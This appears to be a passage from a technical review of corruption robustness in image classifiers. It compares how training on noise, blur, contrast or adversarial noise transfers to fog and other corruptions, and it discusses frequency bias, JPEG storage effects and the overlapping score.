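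The result also fits the table above. Training on contrast teaches a network to recognise faded pictures, and fog fades pictures. Training on fog noise teaches it to recognise full-contrast pictures through clouds. Together, the two experiments suggest that learning to handle the fading helps with fog more than learning to handle the haze, although they used different datasets and starting networks. Contrast training also improved accuracy on some kinds of noise, which surprised Saikia and colleagues, and reduced accuracy on blur. These two changes are harder to explain by frequency.

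For the other end of the spectrum, they fine-tuned on Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur. They also used a smoothing penalty, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values in the output of the network's first layer:

$$\sum_{m,n}\Big(\big|h(m,n+1)-h(m,n)\big| + \big|h(m+1,n)-h(m,n)\big|\Big).$$

Here $h(m,n)$ is the value in row $m$ and column $n$. The penalty discourages the first layer from responding to fine, rapidly changing patterns. The table gives error rates in percent. The corruption error is a plain average over the 15 corruption types, and a pair of networks averages its two predictions.

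| Network or pair | Clean error | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 11.8 | 40.9 |
| AugMix, then contrast | 11.8 | 39.1 |
| AugMix, then noise and blur | 13.2 | 32.5 |
| AugMix with smoothing penalty | 14.8 | 35.9 |
| AugMix with smoothing penalty, then noise and blur | 16.0 | 31.5 |
| Pair: both AugMix | 10.9 | 39.1 |
| Pair: both fine-tuned on noise, blur and contrast | 11.0 | 29.0 |
| Pair: one on noise and blur, one on contrast | 11.4 | 28.4 |
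| The same pair, with smoothing penalty on the first | 11.7 | 25.9 |

The smoothing penalty is the best evidence here for the frequency explanation. With no noise or blur added in training, it reduced errors on all the high-frequency corruptions and increased them on brightness, contrast and fog. *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (2022) reports a related result. Changing the balance of high and low frequencies in the network's Jacobian, which measures how its outputs respond to small changes in each pixel, affected robustness to both corruptions and adversarial attacks.

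The pairs of networks provide weaker support for the frequency explanation. Giving each network one end of the spectrum lowers corruption error by only 0.6 points compared with training both on everything. Most of the further improvement, 2.5 points, comes from the smoothing penalty.

Saikia and colleagues then repeated the experiment with ResNet-50 on all of ImageNet, adding images distorted by other neural networks to the AugMix training. They compared their pair of specialists with two networks trained on AugMix and the distorted images alone. The table gives corruption errors relative to AlexNet's, so lower is better.

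| Corruption | Two similar networks | Two specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 46 | 35 |
| Fog | 53 | 53 |
| Frost | 55 | 50 |
| Brightness | 50 | 47 |
| Gaussian noise | 43 | 36 |
| Motion blur | 49 | 56 |
| Zoom blur | 61 | 66 |

One specialist had trained on contrast and the other on Gaussian noise, so the gains on those two corruptions are not transfer. Error on fog did not change, even though fog is the corruption most similar to contrast under the frequency explanation. The noise and blur specialist may have cancelled out a gain by the contrast specialist. Error on motion blur and zoom blur rose despite the Gaussian blur in training, although both are high-frequency corruptions in Saikia and colleagues' own ranking.

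### Favouring low frequencies without helping on noise

A method that pushes a network towards low frequencies should improve accuracy on noise. Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, tried a fairly direct method on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. For each of the first three convolutional layers, they penalised the difference between the layer's response to its input and its response to a copy of that input with the high frequencies removed.

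Average accuracy on blur rose from 70.9% to 72.8%, and accuracy on fog fell from 70.8% to 68.8%, both as the explanation predicts. But average accuracy on noise fell from 51.5% to 49.6%. Almost all of that loss came from impulse noise, where accuracy fell from 53.4% to 45.9%, while accuracy on Gaussian, shot and speckle noise changed by 0.3 points or less. Ranabhat and colleagues suggest that the method may suppress fine detail that helps to tell classes apart under noise. The smaller differences could be due to chance, but noise accuracy did not show the large gains that Gaussian-noise training produces.

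This agrees with the low-pass filter of Yin and colleagues, which also helped much more with blur than with noise.

Gao and colleagues found almost no transfer between Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur in a vision transformer, which is also hard to explain by frequency. Training on noise should have helped with blur if blur is a high-frequency corruption, as Yin and colleagues class it, or hurt if it is a low-frequency one, as Gao and colleagues class it. Neither classification predicts this result, though Gao and colleagues fine-tuned their networks only briefly, and a longer run might show an effect.

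### Training on the waves themselves

In *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022), Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis trained networks on the same kind of waves used to produce a heat map. They added single waves to the edits that AugMix mixes together, choosing frequencies from the whole spectrum. The waves had a norm of at most 2 in each colour channel, which typically changes a pixel in a 32 by 32 image by about 0.06.

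The table gives error rates in percent on CIFAR-10, averaged over four training runs. The last two columns are for test waves with a norm of 2, at a phase that Soklaski and colleagues left out of training.

| Training | Clean images | CIFAR-10-C | Average over all waves | Worst single wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flips and crops | 5.7 | 27.0 | 46 | 88 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 10.9 | 28 | 83 |
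| AugMix with waves | 5.2 | 9.9 | 9 | 15 |

A classifier's heat map can improve greatly while its benchmark error improves only slightly. AugMix alone reduces the error on CIFAR-10-C by 16 points, although its error on the worst wave is still 83%. Adding waves to the training nearly removes this weakness but lowers the error on CIFAR-10-C by only one more point, partly because AugMix was already within 6 points of its clean error. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and more room to improve, the average error over waves fell from 58% to 31%, but the corruption error fell only from 36.3% to 34.8%.

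At the strongest severity on CIFAR-100-C, adding waves improved accuracy by more than 10 points on several noise and digital corruptions. The only substantial losses were on contrast and impulse noise, which both fade the picture, whereas the added waves leave it at full contrast. This fits the distinction between what a corruption adds and what it does to the picture itself. But fog also fades the picture, and Soklaski and colleagues report no substantial loss there, so fading alone cannot explain the losses.

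They end by asking how reliable the Fourier perspective on robustness is, and in particular whether robustness to waves in one part of the spectrum indicates robustness to corruptions made mostly of those waves. In the fog-noise experiment, it did not. Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, also train on added waves and report better robustness to common corruptions, with a negligible loss of accuracy on clean images. They use the waves to complement ordinary visual edits, which is consistent with waves reproducing only some of the effects of corruptions.

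### Combining opposite biases

Zhang and colleagues expected the two training choices in *FastDINOv2*, an image-size curriculum and noise patches, to favour opposite ends of the frequency spectrum, so they also combined them. They trained on half-size images first and full-size ones later, and added the noise patches during the full-size stage.

The table averages their results within the frequency groups they define. All figures are percent accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes. The last two columns of results are a separate comparison from the first three and use a weaker baseline, trained for 200 passes instead of 250.

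| Group | Baseline, 250 passes | Curriculum | Curriculum and patches | Baseline, 200 passes | Patches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: brightness, contrast, fog, frost | 53.4 | 55.1 | 55.9 | 46.4 | 48.6 |
| Middle: five blurs and snow | 41.9 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 35.0 | 34.5 |
| High: four noises | 32.8 | 30.9 | 57.3 | 22.9 | 47.4 |
| Mixed: five other types | 58.8 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 51.9 | 52.5 |
| Clean images | 78.6 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 73.5 | 74.1 |

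The group averages show the same pattern as the single corruptions. The curriculum improves results slightly on the low group and worsens them slightly on noise, while the patches improve both. The patches make almost no difference to the middle group, although a network that relies less on fine detail should do better on blur.

A network trained with both the curriculum and the patches keeps the full gain on noise and does slightly better in the low-frequency group than one trained with the curriculum alone. If the two methods worked by pulling the network in opposite directions, combining them should cancel some of each gain. And if the patches don't make the network give up fine detail, there is little bias to balance. *FastDINOv2* also labels the curriculum's bias inconsistently, as high-frequency in the text and low-frequency in the caption of its main table.

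The improvement in average robustness also disappeared at a larger scale. With a bigger network and all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the method's error on ImageNet-C was 56.7%, compared with 56.5% for ordinary training. Its main benefit at that scale was shorter training time.

### Removing low frequencies from the images

Fog noise makes low frequencies unreliable in training. Şirin and colleagues instead removed the lowest ones, which produced the gains of up to 40% under fog on texture tasks. They used the discrete cosine transform, which is related to the Fourier transform, and grouped its waves into diagonal bands from coarse to fine. They set the lowest bands to zero in both training and test images, and trained a new network for each number of bands removed.

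On photographs of ground surfaces such as leaves and grass, removing only the lowest frequency band raised ResNet-50's accuracy on uncorrupted images from 69% to 76%, averaged over six training settings. Low frequencies hold most of the energy in these photographs, but they evidently aren't the most useful for recognising a surface. This limits Yin and colleagues' asymmetry argument, because how easily a network can do without low frequencies depends on the task as well as on how much energy they hold.

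On CIFAR-10, by contrast, removing low frequencies raised clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points and produced no comparable gain under fog. At higher fog severities, accuracy fell visibly below clean accuracy. The fog-noise experiment also used CIFAR-10, where networks use a wider range of frequencies and benefit less from losing the lowest ones.

Even on the texture tasks, the best accuracy under fog stayed well below accuracy on clean images. Şirin and colleagues explain that fog also changes high frequencies, as its spectrum shows on a logarithmic scale, and this hurts a network that relies on fine detail. The formula for fog suggests the same effect, because fading weakens fine detail and broad shading by the same factor.

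Moving a network away from low frequencies should also make it more vulnerable to blur. But as Şirin and colleagues removed more bands, accuracy under Gaussian blur sometimes rose, sometimes stayed level and sometimes fell. They attribute this to two competing effects: the finer features describe the classes better, but blur damages them more. The frequency explanation covers the second effect, but the first can outweigh it.

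Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, looked for a general relationship between frequency bias and accuracy on several kinds of test, including ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar. They compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained. They measured each network's low-frequency bias as its accuracy on images without high frequencies divided by its accuracy on ordinary images, and its high-frequency bias the same way but with images without low frequencies.

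Neither score predicted accuracy across all the tests, although the study found an unexpected correlation with high-frequency bias. Some relationships were stronger, weaker or reversed among adversarially trained networks, so a pattern found in those networks may not hold for others. However, the study's robustness score averages over many corruptions, so a gain on noise can cancel a loss on fog. The results therefore count against using frequency bias as a general measure of robustness, but they do not directly test whether the bias predicts which corruptions a network handles well.

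## How noise strength, training recipe and image storage change the result

Noise training does not always reduce accuracy on fog and contrast by much. When Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned their ResNet-50 on half clean and half noisy images, for 30 to 90 passes over the training data, accuracy rose on nine of the twelve ImageNet-C corruptions outside the noise family. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%.

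The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities. The last three columns are for variants of the recipe.

| Tested on | Standard model | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | Gaussian noise, five values of σ | Speckle noise | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 58 | 67 | 55 | 65 |
| Shot noise | 27 | 59 | 65 | 58 | 66 |
| Impulse noise | 24 | 57 | 64 | 49 | 64 |
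| Defocus blur | 39 | 47 | 43 | 43 | 47 |
| Glass blur | 27 | 38 | 33 | 32 | 37 |
| Motion blur | 39 | 43 | 41 | 40 | 43 |
| Zoom blur | 36 | 42 | 37 | 36 | 40 |
| Snow | 33 | 35 | 34 | 34 | 36 |
| Frost | 38 | 44 | 42 | 41 | 46 |
| Fog | 46 | 44 | 45 | 46 | 44 |
| Brightness | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 | 70 |
| Contrast | 39 | 39 | 41 | 41 | 43 |
| Elastic transformation | 45 | 50 | 48 | 47 | 49 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 55 | 50 | 49 | 55 |
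| JPEG compression | 53 | 62 | 60 | 58 | 62 |

With σ = 0.5, glass blur, pixelation, JPEG compression and defocus blur improve the most outside the noise family, by 8 to 11 points each. Contrast stays at 39% and fog loses 2 points. The baseline is the original network rather than one fine-tuned for the same length of time on clean images, so extra training may account for a little of the gain.

### How strong the noise should be

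To find the best strength, Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a series of networks, each with one fixed σ. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C peaked at a σ of about 0.5. The same value worked best on MNIST-C, a test set of corrupted handwritten digits.

The strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a σ of 0.38. A σ of 0.5 is higher, but clipping pixel values at black and white weakens the noise. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so unclipped noise would have a typical norm of 0.5 × √150,528 ≈ 194. After clipping, the norm averages 135, which corresponds to an unclipped σ of about 0.35.

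Rusak and colleagues also trained a network with σ drawn for each image from the benchmark's own five values. It scores 67% on Gaussian noise, compared with 58% for the network trained at σ = 0.5. But it does worse on all four blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression, and its average outside the noise family is 45.2%, compared with 47.1%. They conclude that one well-chosen σ is enough. However, the difference between these two networks could come from noise strength rather than the number of values, because the five values average only 0.20.

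The network trained at σ = 0.5 gains more on blur than the one trained on the five milder values, but does a point or two worse on fog and contrast. This roughly matches the frequency explanation, since stronger noise suppresses more of the fine detail in the linear model of noise training. The differences of a point or two could be chance, because each column is a single network.

Rusak and colleagues chose σ = 0.5 by its score on ImageNet-C itself, so that network's average is probably slightly optimistic. But the choice can't explain gains of 8 to 11 points on single corruptions.

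### Speckle noise and adversarial noise

Because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, Rusak and colleagues repeated the experiment with speckle noise from the extra set. Ten passes of fine-tuning raised the average score over the 15 standard types from 39.2% to 46.4%. Speckle noise closely resembles shot noise, so the 58% score on shot noise is not surprising. The gains of 4 or 5 points on defocus blur, glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression are better evidence of transfer. The score on fog did not change, and the score on contrast rose by 2 points.

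They then let a second network design the noise. This generator turns random numbers into noise one pixel at a time, so neighbouring pixels stay independent. Training alternates between the generator, which learns to increase the classifier's error, and the classifier, which learns to reduce it:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta_\phi),\,y)\big], \qquad \lVert\delta_\phi\rVert = 135.$$

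$L$ is the classifier's loss on image $x$ with label $y$, and $\delta_\phi$ is the generated noise. The fixed norm of 135 matches Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 after clipping. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% gets the generator's current noise, and 20% gets noise from earlier versions of the generator. Without those earlier versions, average accuracy drops by about 2 points.

Adversarial noise training works very well against noise. The Gaussian noise needed to make a model misclassify a typical image has a norm of 39 for the standard model, 75 after training at σ = 0.5, and 137 after adversarial noise training. On other corruptions, though, adversarial noise training raises average accuracy only to 47.7%, from 47.1% with training at σ = 0.5. Accuracy improves by 4 points on contrast and doesn't change on fog.

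Accuracy on snow also rose, from 36% to 39%, when neighbouring pixels in the generator's noise could share a pattern of up to 3 by 3 pixels. Rusak and colleagues note that the learned noise looks like snow.

Adding stylised photographs, which keep an image's content but take their textures from artworks, made a bigger difference. Combined with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5, they raised accuracy on fog from 44% to 57% and on contrast from 39% to 53%, but lowered it by 6 points on both defocus and zoom blur. A network trained on noise can evidently still learn to handle fog from other images in its training set.

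### Why earlier recipes gave weaker results

The earlier experiments differed from this one in several ways at once.

| | Geirhos and colleagues | Ford and colleagues | Rusak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-50, 16 classes | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 |
| Starting point | Random weights | Random weights | Trained on ImageNet |
| Noise | Uniform, standard deviation up to 0.52 | Gaussian, σ drawn from 0 to 0.4 | Gaussian, σ = 0.5 |
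| Clean images | None at full contrast | None, but some nearly clean | Half of each batch |

Rusak and colleagues suggest that Geirhos and colleagues found no transfer from noise because they used far stronger noise. The maximum standard deviations were similar, at 0.5 for Rusak and colleagues and 0.52 for Geirhos and colleagues, but Geirhos and colleagues first cut the image's contrast to 30%. Their strongest noise was therefore equivalent to 0.52/0.3 ≈ 1.7 at full contrast. This makes the suggestion plausible, but neither paper tests it by repeating the 2018 experiment with weaker noise.

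Leaving out clean photographs is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the network trained on both colour photographs and noise still did no better on blur than the standard model.

Rusak and colleagues applied their own recipe to Inception v3 with σ = 0.4, which allows a closer comparison with the results of Ford and colleagues because the architecture is the same. The table gives the percent accuracy before and after noise training. Both sets of scores are for the JPEG files of ImageNet-C, except for the scores on clean images.

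| Tested on | Ford and colleagues | Rusak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.9 → 74.2 | 77.2 → 78.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 36.6 → 40.3 | 42.0 → 60.8 |
| Defocus blur | 31.1 → 32.9 | 33.5 → 43.8 |
| Glass blur | 19.3 → 29.8 | 27.1 → 37.0 |
| Motion blur | 35.3 → 35.3 | 36.1 → 42.8 |
| Frost | 34.0 → 43.5 | 39.6 → 43.7 |
| Fog | 52.4 → 52.3 | 42.2 → 43.3 |
| Contrast | 35.9 → 35.8 | 41.0 → 43.0 |
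| Pixelation | 38.2 → 47.0 | 57.4 → 59.3 |
| JPEG compression | 50.0 → 55.5 | 56.9 → 61.7 |

The two standard models differ by as much as 19 points on a single corruption, so each network's gain over its own standard model is more informative than its final score. Rusak and colleagues' network gains much more on noise, defocus blur and motion blur, while Ford and colleagues' gains more on frost and pixelation. Averaged over the twelve corruptions outside the noise family, the gains are 4.9 points for Rusak and colleagues and 4.0 for Ford and colleagues. This difference is smaller than Rusak and colleagues suggest when they describe the earlier gains as marginal.

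This comparison still changes the starting weights, the share of clean images and how σ is chosen all at once, so it cannot show which of them matters. Rusak and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 with noise for 120 passes, starting from random weights. They report that it did worse than fine-tuning but give no figures. They did not vary the share of clean images.

### The share of clean images

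Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) ran the missing test on a different dataset in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*. They trained a Wide ResNet from random weights on CIFAR-100 for 100 passes, adding Gaussian noise to every image in some passes and to none in the others. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Passes with noise, out of 100 | Clean images | All corruptions | Corruptions other than noise |
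|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.7 | 52.6 | 47.1 |
| 10 | 24.9 | 47.5 | 43.2 |
| 20 | 25.0 | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| 33 | 26.0 | 43.9 | 41.7 |
| 50 | 28.3 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| 100 | 43.4 | 50.7 | 51.9 |

Training on noise can help or hurt average accuracy on the other corruptions, depending on how many clean images accompany it. The network scores almost 6 points higher than with no noise when half the training passes use noise, but lower when every pass does. Even ten noisy passes give most of the gain on corruptions outside the noise family, and they slightly improve accuracy on clean images.

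Wiemann and colleagues alternate whole passes over clean and noisy images instead of mixing the two in each batch. They also shrink the weight updates during noisy passes, in most experiments to 40% of the size of updates from recent clean passes. Larger noisy updates reduced error on corrupted images but raised it on clean ones, as did adding more noisy passes.

They explain the benefit by how noise changes the training loss. For small Gaussian noise, the average loss on noisy copies of an image is approximately

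$$\mathbb{E}[L(x+\delta)] \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

The first-order term vanishes because the noise is as likely to brighten a pixel as to darken it. The remaining term penalises curvature, which favours networks whose loss changes smoothly as pixel values change. Doubling σ quadruples the penalty. The approximation holds only for weak noise, so it is unreliable at σ = 0.5. It also treats all spatial frequencies alike, so it doesn't predict on which corruptions accuracy should improve.

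### Noise on part of the image

Another way to keep some of the training data clean is to add noise to only part of each image. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) add Gaussian noise inside a randomly placed square. *FastDINOv2* later used the same kind of noise patches.

On ImageNet, the noise strength σ was drawn from 0 to 1 and the side of the square from 1 to 250 pixels. Large squares often extend past the edge of the image, so these settings imply that the noise covers about a quarter of the image on average. Training with a very large square amounts to ordinary noise training. Very strong noise wipes out everything inside the square, much like Cutout, which replaces a random square with the dataset's average colour.

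The next table compares adding noise to patches of the image with adding it to the whole image. Corruption error is relative to the standard model, which scores 100, and lower is better. The ImageNet results cover 12 corruption types, nine of which are not types of noise.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy (%) | All corruptions | Corruptions other than noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 96.2 | 100 | 100 |
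| CIFAR-10, whole-image noise | 94.1 | 88.7 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10, noise patches | 96.6 | 79.7 | 85.8 |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.4 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet, whole-image noise | 75.6 | 89.8 | 99.1 |
| ImageNet, noise patches | 76.0 | 87.2 | 96.9 |

On CIFAR-10, training with noise in patches cuts average error on corruptions outside the noise family by 14%, while noise over the whole image gives almost no benefit there. Patches also improve clean accuracy. The benefit on ImageNet is much smaller.

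The comparison by Lopes and colleagues somewhat favours noise patches over whole-image noise. They chose the settings most robust to Gaussian noise among ImageNet networks with at least 76% clean accuracy. Their whole-image network uses a σ of at most 0.1 and still falls below 76%. Rusak and colleagues could use much stronger noise because half their training images were clean. In their comparison, training with whole-image noise at σ = 0.5 averages 47.1% on corruptions outside the noise family, and training with noise patches averages 43.7%.

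On fog, patches add only about 2 points, taking Lopes and colleagues' own standard ResNet-50 from about 52% (converted from its corruption error) to 54%. The gain looks larger in the comparison above, where the standard model gets 46% and σ = 0.5 gets 44%, because Lopes and colleagues started from a different baseline.

Lopes and colleagues also looked at which frequencies their networks use. Training with strong noise over the whole image made the first layer unresponsive to fine detail. When the noise was added only in patches, the first layer still responded to fine detail, but the network's predictions became less sensitive to high-frequency disturbances. On images with the low frequencies removed, the patch-trained network matched the standard model, while the one trained with whole-image noise did worse. This supports the idea that the clean part of each image keeps fine detail useful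 during training.

### JPEG files and uncompressed images

Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C as JPEG files, so each test image has its listed corruption plus some compression damage. Researchers can avoid this damage by running the corruption code on the clean images in memory and passing the results straight to the network. Ford and colleagues tested the same Inception v3 networks both ways, and the table gives the accuracy in percent.

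| Tested on | In memory: standard | In memory: noise-trained | JPEG files: standard | JPEG files: noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, severity 1 | 67.3 | 65.1 | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| Fog, severity 3 | 59.5 | 53.8 | 51.2 | 51.3 |
| Fog, severity 5 | 51.0 | 39.6 | 42.9 | 40.3 |
| Contrast, severity 1 | 68.2 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 63.9 |
| Contrast, severity 3 | 53.9 | 47.6 | 42.0 | 42.4 |
| Contrast, severity 5 | 9.7 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 2.1 |

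At severity 3, noise training lowers accuracy on fog by almost 6 points when the images are kept in memory, but does not lower it when they are saved as JPEG files. Compression lowers the standard model's accuracy on these images by 8 points and the noise-trained model's by only 2 or 3. Averaged over all severities, noise training lowers accuracy on both fog and contrast by about 6 points in memory, but by only 0.1 on the JPEG files.

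A likely reason is that noise training also makes networks more tolerant of JPEG compression. On the benchmark's own JPEG corruption, tested in memory, Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network scores 63.6%, compared with 56.2% for their standard model. A compressed foggy image contains both corruptions, so a gain on compression can cancel a loss on fog. Ford and colleagues don't test this explanation directly.

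Compression also hides much of the benefit of noise training in their experiment. Noise training raises accuracy on Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% when the images are kept in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% when they are saved as JPEG files. At the strongest noise, the noise-trained network classifies 57% of the in-memory images correctly and 10% of the JPEGs, although a person can barely see the difference between the two versions. Rusak and colleagues' networks kept large gains on the compressed noise, so this sensitivity to compression depends on the training recipe.

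Image storage helps explain why several results seem to conflict. Rusak and colleagues used the JPEG files and found near-zero changes on fog and contrast, similar to Ford and colleagues' results on the same files. Yin and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory and found losses of 9 or 10 points. Losses are larger still on CIFAR-10-C, which is stored as uncompressed arrays. Rusak and colleagues' network might also lose more accuracy on uncompressed fog, but they did not test this.

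Lopes and colleagues found the same effect in ResNet-50. Whole-image noise raised the error, relative to the standard model's, by 7% on fog and 5% on contrast for images kept in memory, and by about 1% on each for JPEG files. Noise patches reduced the error on both corruptions by 2 to 5% with either form of storage. In the larger ResNet-200, whole-image noise raised the error on JPEG files by about 6% on both fog and contrast, so compression does not always hide the increase.

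The JPEG files are closer to what a camera would save on a foggy day, since the fog comes before the compression. But uncompressed images are better for measuring transfer from noise to fog because they contain only the corruption under study.

The result also depends on the dataset. On handwritten digits, Rusak and colleagues' noise training raised accuracy on fog from 50% to 91% and on brightness from 88% to 98%. These gains may not carry over to photographs, because a digit is a few bright strokes on a black background and a network can recognise it without much fine detail.

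### Vision transformers and large pretrained models

More recent studies have tried noise training on vision transformers, with mixed results. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned their models only on corrupted images, for at most ten passes through the data, and found almost no change in performance on blurred or clean images. They used a low learning rate and stopped early, which probably limited both the harm and the transfer.

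Wiemann and colleagues fine-tuned the same type of transformer, ViT-B/16, on all of ImageNet for 30 passes, with Gaussian noise in about one pass out of five. Averaged over five runs, its error was lower on all 15 corruptions than that of a transformer fine-tuned only on clean images. The reduction was about 5 percentage points on the three noises and 2 to 3.5 points on the other 12 corruptions, including fog (70.7% to 67.3%) and contrast (81.8% to 79.3%). For ResNet-50, the reductions were about 1 point or less.

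These error rates are much higher than usual. Their standard ResNet-50 misclassifies 87% of foggy images, against 54% for the one in Rusak and colleagues' experiments, so only comparisons within the paper are safe. The gains outside the noise family are also suspiciously even. Fog improved slightly more than blur, whereas blur should have improved more if noise had shifted the transformer towards low frequencies. Occasional noise may instead have made the fine-tuning work better in general. The error on fog and contrast hardly changed when Wiemann and colleagues added noise to sharpness-aware minimisation, a stronger method that looks for solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm.

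They also found that salt-and-pepper noise helped ResNet-50 more than Gaussian noise did, while the transformer usually benefited more from Gaussian noise. They suggest that salt-and-pepper noise stops a convolutional network from relying on a few individual pixels, and that Gaussian noise makes a transformer rely more on local detail. This explanation is tentative because the evidence is a few maps of which image regions the networks use.

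Noise can also be added during pretraining. *Ditch the Denoiser* (2025) trains DINOv2, a method that learns from images without labels, on a planned sequence of noise conditions. Accuracy on noisy ImageNet images improved substantially, and it improved most at a σ of 255 on the 0–255 scale, where many images are unrecognisable to people. The reported gains are for noise, including shot and speckle noise, so they don't show how this training affects accuracy on images with fog or altered contrast.

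Preprocessing can change a large model's sensitivity to noise without retraining. Most classifiers subtract a fixed mean from each colour channel and divide by a fixed standard deviation. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) links these constants to the greater noise sensitivity of transformers trained with CLIP, which learns from images and their captions. With the usual ImageNet divisor of 0.229 for red, noise with σ = 0.1 added before preprocessing reaches the first layer with σ = 0.1/0.229 ≈ 0.44. If the same noise is added after preprocessing, σ stays at 0.1, and the noise is less than a quarter as strong relative to the image. Models in two papers that report the same σ may therefore have been trained on very different images.

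## Predicting transfer from the similarity of two corruptions

Transfer depends on the strength of the training corruption, the share of clean images and the file format, so a table of transfer results made for one network may not hold for another. In 2021, two groups proposed ways to predict transfer from how similarly two corruptions affect a neural network. The overlapping score compares networks trained on each corruption. The minimal sample distance uses a network trained on neither corruption and compares how far the training images and the test corruption shift its features.

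### The overlapping score

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, describe two corruptions as overlapping when robustness to one goes with robustness to the other. To measure this for corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, they train three copies of the same network: a standard model on clean images, $m_1$ with $c_1$ added to the training set, and $m_2$ with $c_2$ added. The robustness of a network $m$ to a corruption $c$ is its accuracy on the corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones:

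$$R_c^m = \frac{A_c^m}{A_{\text{clean}}^m}.$$

The overlapping score is then

$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{standard}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{standard}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{standard}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{standard}}}\right)\right\}.$$

The first fraction is the gain on $c_2$ from training on $c_1$, divided by the gain on $c_2$ from training on $c_2$ itself. The second fraction is the same with $c_1$ and $c_2$ swapped. If the two corruptions are identical, both fractions and the score equal 1. If the average of the two fractions is negative, the score is 0.

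The invented noise, blur and fog table from the first section can serve as an example. If all the networks are equally accurate on clean images, the clean accuracies cancel out, and each fraction is a ratio of gains in percentage points.

| Pair | Training on first, testing on second | Training on second, testing on first | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and blur | 6/28 = 0.21 | 0/35 = 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
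| Blur and fog | −2/12 = −0.17 | 0/28 = 0 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Noise and fog | −15/12 = −1.25 | −6/35 = −0.17 | −0.71 | 0 |

Noise and fog have a similarity score of 0, as do blur and fog, but training on noise lowers accuracy on fog by 15 points, while training on blur lowers it by 2. Noise and blur have a single score of 0.11, although transfer occurs only from noise to blur.

Laugros and colleagues computed the score for every pair of the 15 standard ImageNet-C corruptions, using 100 ImageNet classes and two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. They trained 30 networks from scratch, corrupting half the images in each batch. The computation took two weeks on one graphics processor.

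The three noises overlapped strongly with one another. Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage texture, also overlapped significantly. The other types, such as brightness, overlapped less with the rest. The two networks gave very similar scores, and Laugros and colleagues suggest that the score does not depend on the architecture.

That claim is probably too strong. On the 50-class ImageNet subset of Dodge and Karam, noise training gained 2 of the 39 points available on blur, and blur training lost 3 points on noise, which gives an overlapping score of 0. The results of Gao and colleagues suggest the same. Both groups fine-tuned pretrained networks, so the overlap may depend on training from scratch.

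The fractions can also be misleading when the standard model is already accurate on a corruption. If training on brightness raises accuracy on brightness by only 2 points, and training on another corruption raises it by 1 point, the other corruption gets a fraction of 0.5, even though a 1-point difference could easily be due to chance.

### One-way transfer and hidden losses

Real experiments show the same problems as the invented table. In the 2016 blur experiments of Vasiljevic and colleagues, training on camera shake gave 81% of the possible gain on heavy defocus, but training on heavy defocus gave only 52% of the possible gain on camera shake. These percentages, calculated from the experiments' top-5 accuracies, are the two fractions in the formula. The overlapping score is 0.67, which is too low for the first direction and too high for the second.

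Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, found a larger difference. They trained ResNet-50s on clean images plus one type of edit, using edits like the ones people use to get banned images past automatic filters. One edit shrinks the picture and pastes it onto an unrelated photograph. Another pastes the shrunken picture onto a blurred copy of itself. Training on the first improved accuracy on the second by more than 30%, but the reverse improved accuracy by less than 10%.

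They do not explain this difference, but it may come from the backgrounds. An unrelated photograph is misleading, so the network has to find the small picture and ignore everything around it. A blurred copy shows the same object as the small picture, so the network can get the right answer without learning to ignore the background.

In *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations*, Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18s on one corruption at a time, again with half of each batch clean. On CIFAR-100, zoom blur was the best single corruption to train on by the average over all test conditions, but it lowered accuracy on clean images and brightness-corrupted images. An overlapping score can't be lower than 0, so it can't represent such a loss.

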